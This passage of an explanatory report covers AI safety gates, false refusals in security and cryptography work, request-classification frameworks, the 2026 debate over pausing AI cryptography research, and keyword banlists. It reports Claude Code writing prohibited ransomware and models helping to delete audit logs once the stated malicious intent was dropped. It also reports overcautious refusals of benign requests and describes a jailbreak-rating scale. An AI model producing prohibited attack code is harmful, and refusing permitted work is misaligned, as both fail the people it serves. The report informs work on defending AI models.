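# Safety gates on AI models and legitimate technical work: false refusals, keyword lists and refusals that preserve progress

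## What a safety gate is and why technical work runs into it

A safety gate is an automatic check that can stop, delay or redirect an AI model's answer because of its subject or likely use. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI put gates around their strongest models to keep them from helping with cyberattacks, biological weapons and other serious harm. These gates also interrupt legitimate work in security, programming and biology, because much of that work closely resembles what the companies want to stop.

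Graham Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes a small case from April 2026. Helton, who writes about red teaming (attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points), asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help pick out interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks. Most developers use git to track changes to their code, and a hook is a script that git runs automatically at a set moment, such as just before it records a change. Helton got an error: the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy and had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". Below the error were a form for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which security workers can ask for wider access, and suggestions to edit the last message, start a new session, or switch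 to the older Claude Sonnet 4.

It is unclear what set the gate off. The topic alone may have been enough, since hooks run code automatically and are therefore useful to attackers too. The trigger may also have been text that Helton never typed. Everything a language model takes in to produce an answer is its context, which can include files, search results and the output of tools as well as the conversation so far. In a chat, the user types most of the context. In Claude Code, the user sets a task, and the model then opens files, runs commands, reads the results and picks its next step, often for hours. Such a run is called an agent session. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a change from models that complete a few lines in an editor to models that work on their own for hours or even days. Much of the text a gate checks in such a session is text the user has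 never looked at, and the gate can fire at any of several hundred steps.

### Where a request can stop

The model itself may decline, because developers train it to turn down certain requests. The refusal is written in ordinary prose, in the same tone as any other answer, and the user can reply and try to resolve it by explaining the request. The refusal may also be partial. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained this coding agent to comply fully with low-risk requests and to "safe-complete" riskier ones, which means giving the most helpful answer it can while leaving out the dangerous part.

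Models learn to refuse during training, and how often they refuse changes from one version to the next. OpenAI gave several models the same multiple-choice test on the hands-on knowledge behind each stage of making a biological weapon. GPT-5.2-thinking refused or safe-completed 30% of the questions. GPT-5.2-Codex, a related model built for programming, did so for 0.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex for 8.3%. Someone who switches models can therefore see a quite different refusal rate for the same work.

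A separate, smaller AI system called a classifier can also read a request or an answer and score how likely it is to fall in a forbidden category. If the score is too high, the surrounding software withholds the answer, whatever the main model would have written. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse". OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex covers prompts, tool calls and outputs. It combines a high-recall detector, which misses as little as possible and so raises many false alarms, with a classifier that reasons about what it reads. A user blocked by a classifier sees the kind of error Helton did, which comes from outside the conversation and can't be argued with. On Fable 5 the block looks milder, because the user sees a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead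 (a fallback).

Safety gates can also apply to a whole account. OpenAI tracks each account's risk over time, gives strikes, and has experts review the serious cases. Users who often do high-risk security work with GPT-5.3-Codex must verify their identity to keep its advanced abilities, and those who keep asking for harmful actions can lose access to the model. Because these restrictions depend on a pattern of use, they can take effect even when the user's current request is harmless.

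Users often can't tell which of these checks blocked a request, and one check can block what another would have let through. The biosecurity group SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared variants of OpenAI's current flagship model with different checks switched on. An early variant without the system-level biology classifiers rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while the variants with full production safeguards always refused them. After SecureBio reported the gap, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of the requests without the classifiers, a change that members of the public using the production version would not have noticed.

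### Dual use and the two kinds of error

The only evidence available to a gate is text and account history, and in security work these often fit a defender and an attacker equally well. Knowledge or work that serves both is called dual use. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person asking may want to repair the flaws and report them responsibly, or may want to break into a system that runs the same code. OpenAI doesn't count some requests as dual use, such as stealing credentials or deploying malware on other people's systems without permission, but it treats vulnerability research and large-scale scanning as ambiguous.

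A false refusal is a block on a harmless request, such as Helton's git question. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports two more from soon after Fable 5 came out. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research in IBM's X-Force security group, wrote that the model rejected anything even loosely connected with security, including reading a blog post. The security veteran Matt Suiche found that the words "write secure code" were enough to trigger a refusal. These anecdotes don't show how often false refusals happen, but similar complaints arose about other companies' models. In August 2026, Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

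A missed misuse is a harmful request that the gate lets through. Helton encountered something close to this. A few days after the application, Anthropic approved Helton for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" but still prohibited writing ransomware. Claude Code, which had recently blocked Helton's question about git, then wrote ransomware for Helton anyway. Helton was testing the limits and attacked nobody, but this was the only request in the episode that Anthropic had expressly ruled out.

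A company that wants to catch more misuse with the same classifier has to block more harmless work. Its safety margin is the set of requests it deliberately blocks even though they are probably harmless.

### The misuse that gates are meant to prevent

The argument for accepting some false refusals is based on what happens when nothing stops a harmful request. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers).

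One of the cyber cases is espionage. Anthropic attributes it to a group with a Russian-speaking operator, whose methods and targets fit Russian state interests and which public reporting links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones. It used AI for nearly every stage of the work. When a security product began detecting the group's malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders have long relied on new detections to slow attackers down. Anthropic worries that a loop like this one can, at least in theory, remove that delay.

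Anthropic also disrupted several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys developers had left in them. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied sign-in tokens for more than 40 corporate clients in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

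Two of these cases show how a gate that relies on a user's identity or record can fail. One attacker used a stolen API key (the credential by which a program reaches a model) for about three weeks, so a check on the account would have assessed the victim instead of the attacker. Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the attacker had broken into and extorted. Even a true history of responsible reports would not have shown whether that person's next request was legitimate.

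Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and it says they are not typical. It also sells the safeguards that the cases show are needed. The cases establish that serious attackers got Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to do a great deal of work despite the checks on them. They are weaker evidence about uplift, which is what a model adds to what the user could already do with other tools, because nobody can rerun the same intrusions without Claude. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos, and it credits the stricter safeguards on those models. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Fable 5 went on sale less than three months before the period ended, and Anthropic withdrew it for part of that time.

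### From narrow filters to broad ones

The gates of 2025 had a narrow target. Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains that the model's classifiers are designed to detect work towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially long end-to-end workflows, and that Anthropic does not intend them to block general science. But they could also catch people with no interest in weapons. Anthropic warns on the same page that encoded text may set them off because it resembles an attempt to hide a message. Its examples include git commit hashes, which appear throughout any programmer's session because git labels every saved change with one of these strings of letters and digits.

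Cybersecurity came next, on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model could do this, but it had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's tests. In simulated network attacks, it solved 80% of the scenarios, against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Because it could not rule the capability out, OpenAI switched on the safeguards as a precaution. It warned the same day that developers and security professionals might be affected while it calibrated its classifiers.

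Claude Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. Anthropic introduced them in April with Opus 4.7, alongside the verification programme, and Helton ran into the new restrictions that month. Also in April, Anthropic gave the much stronger Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, released on 9 June with much broader gates, was its first attempt to sell a model of that class to everybody. The cyber classifiers covered offensive tasks in general as well as the exploitation of particular flaws. In biology, Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough, partly because the underlying model had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell. Most requests about biology or chemistry therefore went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that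 it had made the gates stricter than ideal so it could release the model sooner, and said they fired in under 5% of sessions on average.

Three days later, the government issued an export control directive after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. As Anthropic recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5*, it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and then brought Fable 5 back. For a company deciding how strict to be, the episode was a reminder that failing to catch misuse can take a product off the market, which complaints about false refusals had not done.

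Since then, Anthropic has narrowed its biology gates, while security gates have stayed wide as models have become better at attacks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published in August, reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mostly benefiting people with everyday health and study questions. The standard release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that researchers use to show that a flaw is real, as eWeek reported in *GPT-6 Astra*. In September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber abilities had grown. Anthropic had reduced false positives compared with Fable 5 at launch, but still expected the gates to fire more often than those on its Opus 5 model.

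The models current in December 2026 still use this arrangement. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with both trained refusals and system-level biology classifiers, the two layers that SecureBio tested separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the newest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, share one underlying model, and that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to all users. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also says that the two differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards. Organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

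## Deciding which requests to stop, with cryptography as the example

A company building a safety gate must first decide which requests the gate should stop. In security, the subject of a request isn't enough to decide this, because so much of the work is dual use. Anthropic has published four classes of request for Fable 5, and researchers at the AI security company Irregular have proposed a way to score individual requests. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and shows who sent it, is a hard case for both approaches, because researchers learn how safe a cipher is by trying to break it.

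### Anthropic's four classes

After bringing Fable 5 back in the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. The list sorts requests by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. Its examples include ransomware, programs that wipe disks, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from antivirus software, and moving stolen data to a machine outside the owner's control. It concedes that defenders regularly do some of these things. For example, a team testing its own company's defences may try to get past the antivirus software. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because the techniques can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

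High-risk dual use includes the daily work of people who attack systems with permission. They develop exploits, gain extra privileges on machines they have entered, and move from there to other machines. Anthropic also puts security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems in this class. Whether the work is legitimate or criminal depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, and a classifier that reads the text can't check either. Anthropic therefore expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

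Low-risk dual-use work, which leans towards defence, includes scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, and testing cryptographic protocols such as TLS, which secures the connection between a browser and a website. Anthropic expects to allow many requests for this work, but it blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of its safety margin.

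The benign class covers secure coding, debugging, installing patches, searching logs for signs of an intrusion, taking malware apart to see how it works, and asking about old vulnerabilities. Anthropic does not intend to block any of this and regards a block as a likely false positive. Matt Suiche complained about a refusal of work in this class, which he said was triggered by the words "write secure code".

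Some benign and prohibited tasks are closely related. Anthropic's list classes reverse engineering malware as benign and debugging it as prohibited, but an analyst who wants to watch a broken sample run may have to debug it first. Anthropic says it may change the list as it learns how the classifiers perform in use.

### The uplift test

Anthropic divides vulnerability finding into two classes according to how much uplift Fable would provide. If other widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find and fix it too. If the flaw is so complex that only a top security expert would normally find it, Anthropic wants to block the search. In both cases, it blocks automatic exploit writing, since an attacker can sometimes build an exploit from just a public report or a security patch.

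So much is allowed because of a long-standing view among security researchers that defenders gain more than attackers from a responsible public report of a flaw. Anthropic notes that the US government takes the same position.

Log4Shell shows how the answer changes with time. It was a flaw in Log4j, logging software that many Java programs use, and became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to illustrate a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model past its safeguards. The scale has four axes: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. If the technique gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring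 stops and the level is 0.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. In December 2021 this would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today it rates 0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The model's output is essentially the same in both cases, but in 2021 it would have given an attacker something nobody else had.

Uplift is sensible to measure but hard to turn into a rule that a classifier can apply. When a user asks a model to check some code, nobody yet knows whether the code contains an easy flaw, a hard one or none. The test is also strictest where the model would help defenders most, on flaws that only the strongest model can find. And what counts as uplift changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, so a search that Anthropic blocks in June may be acceptable by autumn, although neither the request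 nor Fable has changed.

### Scoring the content of a request

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, score each request on five properties and leave it to the company to decide which combinations to refuse. Most of them work at Irregular, and the UK AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. Their raters ignore what the user says about the purpose of a request and consider only its technical substance. The five properties are:

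- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the model would carry out, from almost none to nearly all of it.
- Offensive risk: the harm to expect if the user is an attacker, from negligible to catastrophic. Raters consider how far the harm could spread, how soon somebody would notice it and whether anyone could undo it.
- Technical complexity: the expertise that the answer displays, from a novice's to that of a specialist with ten or more years in the field.
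- Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve the security of the user or the user's organisation, from negligible to essential.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often honest users ask for this kind of thing, from almost never to routinely.

Four versions of a request about a private Python codebase illustrate the first property. Searching the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Searching it for common web vulnerabilities contributes a little, since an attacker would still have to exploit them. If the model also writes the exploits, it contributes meaningfully. If it then finds targets on the internet and runs the exploits against them, it carries out most of the attack.

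Contribution, complexity and risk together estimate an answer's value to an attacker. Contribution and complexity indicate how much more likely the attack is to succeed with the model's help. A large contribution matters little if the task is so simple that anybody could have done it. Risk indicates how bad a successful attack would be. One answer may be useful in several attacks, so Linder and colleagues suggest estimating its value for each attack and then taking either the average or the worst case.

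Defensive benefit and frequency together indicate an answer's value to defenders. Complexity can count toward this value as well as toward the danger, because a difficult answer helps defenders who lack the expertise to work it out themselves. Linder and colleagues deliberately add up the benefit over everybody who asks but judge the danger from a single answer, on the grounds that a small share of attacks causes most of the harm.

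A company can then turn the scores into a decision tree. Linder and colleagues give three examples and recommend none of them. The strictest tree uses only two properties, and allows a request if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. They acknowledge that this would block a lot of useful work. One of their examples is a request to review a website's DNS configuration (the settings that connect its name to its address) and suggest adding cryptographic signatures and other protections. The request contributes almost nothing to an attack and has a significant defensive benefit. But its offensive risk is scored as medium, so the strictest tree blocks it, while the other two allow it.

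Risk alone can determine whether a request should be stopped. The experts wrote a pair of requests that score the same for contribution, complexity, benefit and frequency, but the first is low risk and the second is high risk. The first asks for a script that searches a company's cloud account for common mistakes, such as storage that too many people can open, to check that the company's detection tools notice them. The second asks the model to install a data-classification system from a zip file on the web, scan all the company's storage for personal and financial records, and make "secure offsite backups" of sensitive documents. If the second user is an attacker, the "backup" sends the company's most sensitive documents to somebody else.

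The cloud request also appears in another pair as the one to refuse, under a policy that is stricter about contribution. So two companies could agree on every score and still build quite different gates.

### Rules based on topic or stated intent

A company could instead refuse by topic, using a list such as MITRE ATT&CK, the best-known catalogue of attackers' techniques, but this would group together requests that carry different risks. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a guide to making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. ATT&CK and two other established schemes put both requests in the same category. Yet Windows administrators do this all the time, it takes little skill, and antivirus software is likely to notice abuse. On the Cisco device, it is rare in honest work and needs an expert, and abuse is harder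 to detect. The framework rates the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less frequent. A rule based only on the technique would probably refuse Helton's question about git hooks, which also run code automatically.

Rules based on stated purpose also fail because they mostly stop attackers who announce their intent. Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords, download them and delete the audit logs. All three refused when the request began with an openly malicious introduction, but complied with the same instructions without it.

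The models also refused to help scrape a website with bot defences, a less damaging request than the one they had complied with. Anthropic leaves scraping and anti-bot evasion out of its cyber classifiers.

This small comparison is the only test on actual models that Linder and colleagues report. To develop the framework itself, security experts wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious requests, scored them, and looked for pairs with identical scores that a reasonable policy might treat differently. Each such pair led to a new property or a sharper definition, and the experts stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples. This is a good way to find distinctions that a scheme has missed. It does not provide an estimate of how many false refusals a gate would produce or how many misuses it would miss, because Linder and colleagues did not build one.

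The experts also scored everything by hand, and they sometimes disagreed. For example, they disputed whether extracting data from the file where Windows servers store account passwords takes one to three years of experience or three to ten. Frequency was even harder to score, because each expert judged it from the places they had worked. Linder and colleagues think measured data should replace expert opinion here.

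A more serious weakness is that the framework scores one request at a time, so an attacker can divide an attack into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite GTG-1002, an AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, as a case where safeguards on individual requests were not enough. They consider their framework necessary but not sufficient, and want companies to add checks that cover a series of requests.

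The framework and Anthropic's list also differ in how they account for change over time. Uplift, as Anthropic measures it, falls as other models catch up. Linder and colleagues define technical complexity by years of human experience and deliberately keep it independent of what models can do. Finding Log4Shell by reading the source code would therefore get the same complexity score today as in 2021. Anthropic's list has no equivalent of the framework's frequency measure. Anthropic blocks penetration testing even though it describes it as day-to-day work for professionals.

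### Six cryptographic tasks

Only one of the six tasks below, TLS testing, is on Anthropic's list. The other placements are inferences from the definitions given by Anthropic and by Linder and colleagues.

| Task | Likely class on Anthropic's list | Help to an attacker | Value to defenders | Frequency in honest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing a standard cipher | Benign | Almost none | Significant | Common |
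| Fixing a timing leak | Benign, if somebody has already identified the leak | Minimal | Moderate | Occasional |
| Testing TLS | Low-risk dual use | Minimal | Significant | Common |
| Proving a lattice scheme secure | Not listed, closest to benign | Almost none directly | Significant or essential | Very rare |
| Factoring a challenge number | Not listed, closest to low-risk dual use | Minimal with known methods, large with a new one | Moderate | Very rare |
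| Seeking a new attack on an algorithm in use | High-risk dual use | Meaningful, with high or catastrophic risk | Essential, if defenders hear first | Very rare |

Programmers build standard, public ciphers into products every day, and ransomware uses the same ciphers. One request in the framework is for a script that encrypts everything in a Windows system folder on a remote machine. Linder and colleagues rate its defensive benefit as negligible and find almost no legitimate use for it. The encryption code in that script could be identical to the code in a password manager, so a gate has to check whose files the program will encrypt. In an agent session, that information may appear many steps before or after the encryption code.

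A program has a timing leak when it takes slightly longer with some secret keys than with others, which lets someone who measures the time carefully work out the key. Repairing a known leak is benign, but an engineer also needs to confirm that the leak is real, and the most convincing test is to try to recover a key, which looks a lot like developing an exploit. Installing the repair can seem suspicious too. Linder and colleagues include a request to replace OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a modified version and exclude it from all future updates. Either someone maintaining a patched copy or someone planting a back door might make that request.

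TLS tests are routine, but they fall in the class in which Anthropic blocks a large fraction of requests. The framework can also disadvantage this kind of work if a policy relies heavily on frequency, because many legitimate and necessary jobs in cryptography are rare. For example, the framework rates installing a certificate to inspect encrypted traffic as "quite uncommon", because administrators typically do so at setup and again when the certificate needs renewal.

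Challenge numbers are large products of two primes, published for researchers to factor. RSA, an older and still common encryption method, is safe only while such numbers are hard to factor. The challenge numbers protect nobody's data, and running well-known software on one gives attackers little that they don't already have. But the same software works on a real key of the same length, and a user who finds a much faster method has found an attack on RSA.

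The last task in the table is the most useful to both attackers and defenders. The usual argument for letting people look for flaws is weaker here, because it assumes that defenders can fix the flaws they learn about. A software company can often patch a bug within days, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm means changing every system that uses it, which can take years. The replacement also doesn't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied.

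### Why attack and proof need the same mathematics

In practice, proving a scheme secure and attacking an algorithm often depend on each other, though they look like opposites in the table.

Cryptographers support the security of a public-key scheme by proving that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem they believe to be hard. Nobody has an unconditional proof that any practical scheme is secure. In lattice cryptography, the problem is typically to find a very short route between points of a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions. The proof is a procedure that turns any method of breaking the scheme into a method of solving the problem, with little extra computation. If the fastest way to solve the problem takes 2^128 steps, which is far beyond any computer, then breaking the scheme can't take much less. If somebody finds a way to solve the problem in 2^80 steps,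 the proof is still correct, but it guarantees only that an attack takes about 2^80 steps.

The value of a security proof depends on how hard the underlying problem is, which researchers estimate by looking for faster ways to solve it. Designers choose key sizes by estimating what the best known attack could break. A researcher who wants to defend a lattice scheme may spend most of a session looking for faster ways to solve lattice problems. A gate that checks the session halfway through can't determine whether the work will produce an attack or evidence that no better attack of that kind exists, and the researcher may not know either.

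Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with Mythos Preview. The first significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The second is a new way to attack a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full version has. Neither attack affects systems in production.

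Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, records that the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed this kind of work. The world is moving from older public-key algorithms to post-quantum ones, which rely on newer problems, and HAWK is one of many candidates. Green could think of no better time for a powerful new tool for publicly finding weaknesses. At best, he thought, cryptographers will gain real confidence in the problems they have chosen. His one reservation was that AI might undermine all of the hard problems at once.

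Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a full attack, such as the one on HAWK, is easy to verify because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. To a classifier, though, a program that recovers keys and forges signatures closely resembles an exploit. Subtler results, such as the faster attack on shortened AES, need other evidence. A proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, helps, but human experts still have to make sure that the theorem states what it should.

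*Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, shows how a simple rule can misjudge this kind of research. The entry was written automatically, and the OECD does not present these entries as its official view. It classes the July findings as a hazard and rejects the label "beneficial use" because the AI found weaknesses that could cause harm. It does not account for the benefit of finding them before anyone relies on the scheme.

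Mathematics useful for attacking cryptography can also come from outside the field. In early October 2026, OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, the release made some of the world's leading cryptographers worry about what further advances in mathematics might make possible. Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, quotes a security expert at Johns Hopkins University: "We might lose public key cryptography." A gate that stopped every step towards breaking public key cryptography would have to cover much of number theory and the study of algorithms.

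### November and December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. An internal Claude model found the results, and a computer checked the proofs. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice scheme. The attack needs a quantum computer and applies to certain structured lattices, whose extra symmetry allows smaller keys.

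In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) judges that the attack would take astronomical resources to threaten the systems in use today. The attack does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers against the mainstream lattice schemes, and it does not affect unstructured lattices. Shafi Goldwasser received the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and is a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, written for a general audience, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) similarly explains that the finding concerns the new mathematical puzzles that cryptographers are designing against quantum computers, not the ones that protect most data now.

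The same evening, The Information published *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. It reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026) relays more from that report: Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know" and warned that a breakthrough could be worse than the flaws that force emergency patches across many websites. OpenAI declined to comment.

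In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a more pressing problem than the lattice attack. Each had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had told the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates. They saw no immediate threat to the public and no effect on the official US post-quantum standards. Both said they were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

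The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks codes for the US government and also advises it on protecting its own systems. According to two anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, the agency had meanwhile asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three had done so. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and according to one source Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention a pause in their joint statement.

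The sources also described rules that the NSA had proposed to the companies. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would see any significant code-breaking finding first. Commercial users of AI models would face limits on searching cryptographic algorithms for flaws. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites Axios as reporting that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

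### Whether to slow discovery until systems are repaired

The case for a pause rests on how long repairs take. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that they are "aggressively" bringing forward their own systems' move to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Both companies are rich and know what the weaknesses are, so banks, hospitals and makers of cheap devices will probably take longer. Until they finish, criminals and spies could use a published attack immediately. Even an unpublished attack could leak, which is a reason to pause the search for weaknesses as well as publication.

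In a podcast interview quoted by Geo News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought it was right for the government to decide who sees such work and when. He treats encryption as something of a special case, so he was not arguing for government control of AI research in general.

Goldwasser accepts that people who find a weakness in a system in use should disclose it responsibly, and may need time to assess it and prepare a remedy. But Goldwasser opposes slowing down the research itself, because other countries and laboratories can find the same mathematics. Goldwasser also argues that cryptography owes its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument with approval in their joint statement. They add that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly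 because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Their position is awkward because both companies have reportedly stopped such work.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, also opposes the NSA's proposals. Writing for ITIF, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that having fewer researchers looking for flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro cites two past episodes. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device to which the government would have held spare keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptographic protections, including an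 official standard for generating random numbers. The agency that issued the standard later withdrew the algorithm.

This history is a good reason to be wary of letting the NSA see every finding first, since an agency that breaks codes has a motive to keep some weaknesses secret. It is less relevant to whether any subscriber should be able to use a frontier model to look for weaknesses in an algorithm that banks still use.

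Other critics doubt that a pause can work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the anonymous sources in the Geo News report said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that major companies and independent experts also expect controls to harm national security.

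If the 90-day estimate is roughly right, a pause in the United States can keep a weakness hidden from a determined rival for about three months. That helps an organisation that is close to finishing its repairs, but does little for the rest of the internet, where repairs will take years. Defenders also lose the early warning that might have persuaded them to hurry. On these figures, withholding the details of a discovery looks easier to justify than avoiding the discovery. However, the estimate comes second-hand from an anonymous source, and a rival with an equally strong model might still not think to look in the right place.

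### What would reach ordinary users

Most of the reported restrictions, such as the pauses and Chen's instruction, apply to the companies' own staff. Security clearances would affect people in the AI industry, including the many foreign experts at American companies. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers might even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

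Two of the measures would affect customers. One is the NSA's proposed limit on commercial users, but its scope is still unknown. The other is promised in the joint statement, and Geo News describes it as a restriction on customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI say this measure is already under way.

Read literally, the promise fully covers only one of the six tasks, which is seeking a new attack on an algorithm in use. Implementing a cipher, fixing a timing leak, testing TLS and factoring a challenge number with existing software would remain possible, subject to existing gates. An attack on HAWK would also fall outside the promise, since HAWK is a candidate that few people depend on. The shortened version of AES is less clear. Nobody uses it to protect data, but people attack it to learn about the full cipher, which is in use almost everywhere.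 A security proof for a widely used scheme is similarly unclear whenever the mathematician has to look for a faster attack as part of the work.

The two companies have not said in the statement how their safeguards will draw these lines. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 already blocks a large fraction of a class that includes research on TLS, which suggests that the safeguards may err on the side of caution. Cryptographers may also set off gates unrelated to cryptography. Anthropic has warned that encoded text can trigger its weapons classifiers, and keys, hashes and encrypted messages look much like encoded text.

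## Recognising a request: keyword lists and trained classifiers

A company that wants to block certain requests needs software to recognise them. The simplest tool is a keyword banlist, a list of words or text patterns that trigger a block wherever they appear. Companies such as Anthropic now use trained classifiers, which score the text as a whole. A classifier can take account of the rest of the sentence, but its score can still depend heavily on vocabulary, and it may react to text that the user never wrote.

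### A small keyword banlist

Suppose a banlist has four entries: "exploit", "payload", "break" and "key recovery". The software searches each request for these terms and blocks the request if it finds one. The search is fast and takes little computing power, and anyone who can see the list can work out why the software blocked a request. The table shows what happens to seven invented requests. The first five are harmless and the last two are harmful.

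| Request | Entry found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Why does this loop break before the last row?" | break | Blocked (false refusal) |
| "Add the order number to the JSON payload." | payload | Blocked (false refusal) |
| "Write a key recovery page for customers who lose their backup key." | key recovery | Blocked (false refusal) |
| "Suggest a breakfast menu for forty guests." | none | Allowed |
| "Check that this form rejects an empty password." | none | Allowed |
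| "Write an exploit for the clinic's booking server so I can copy its patient records." | exploit | Blocked |
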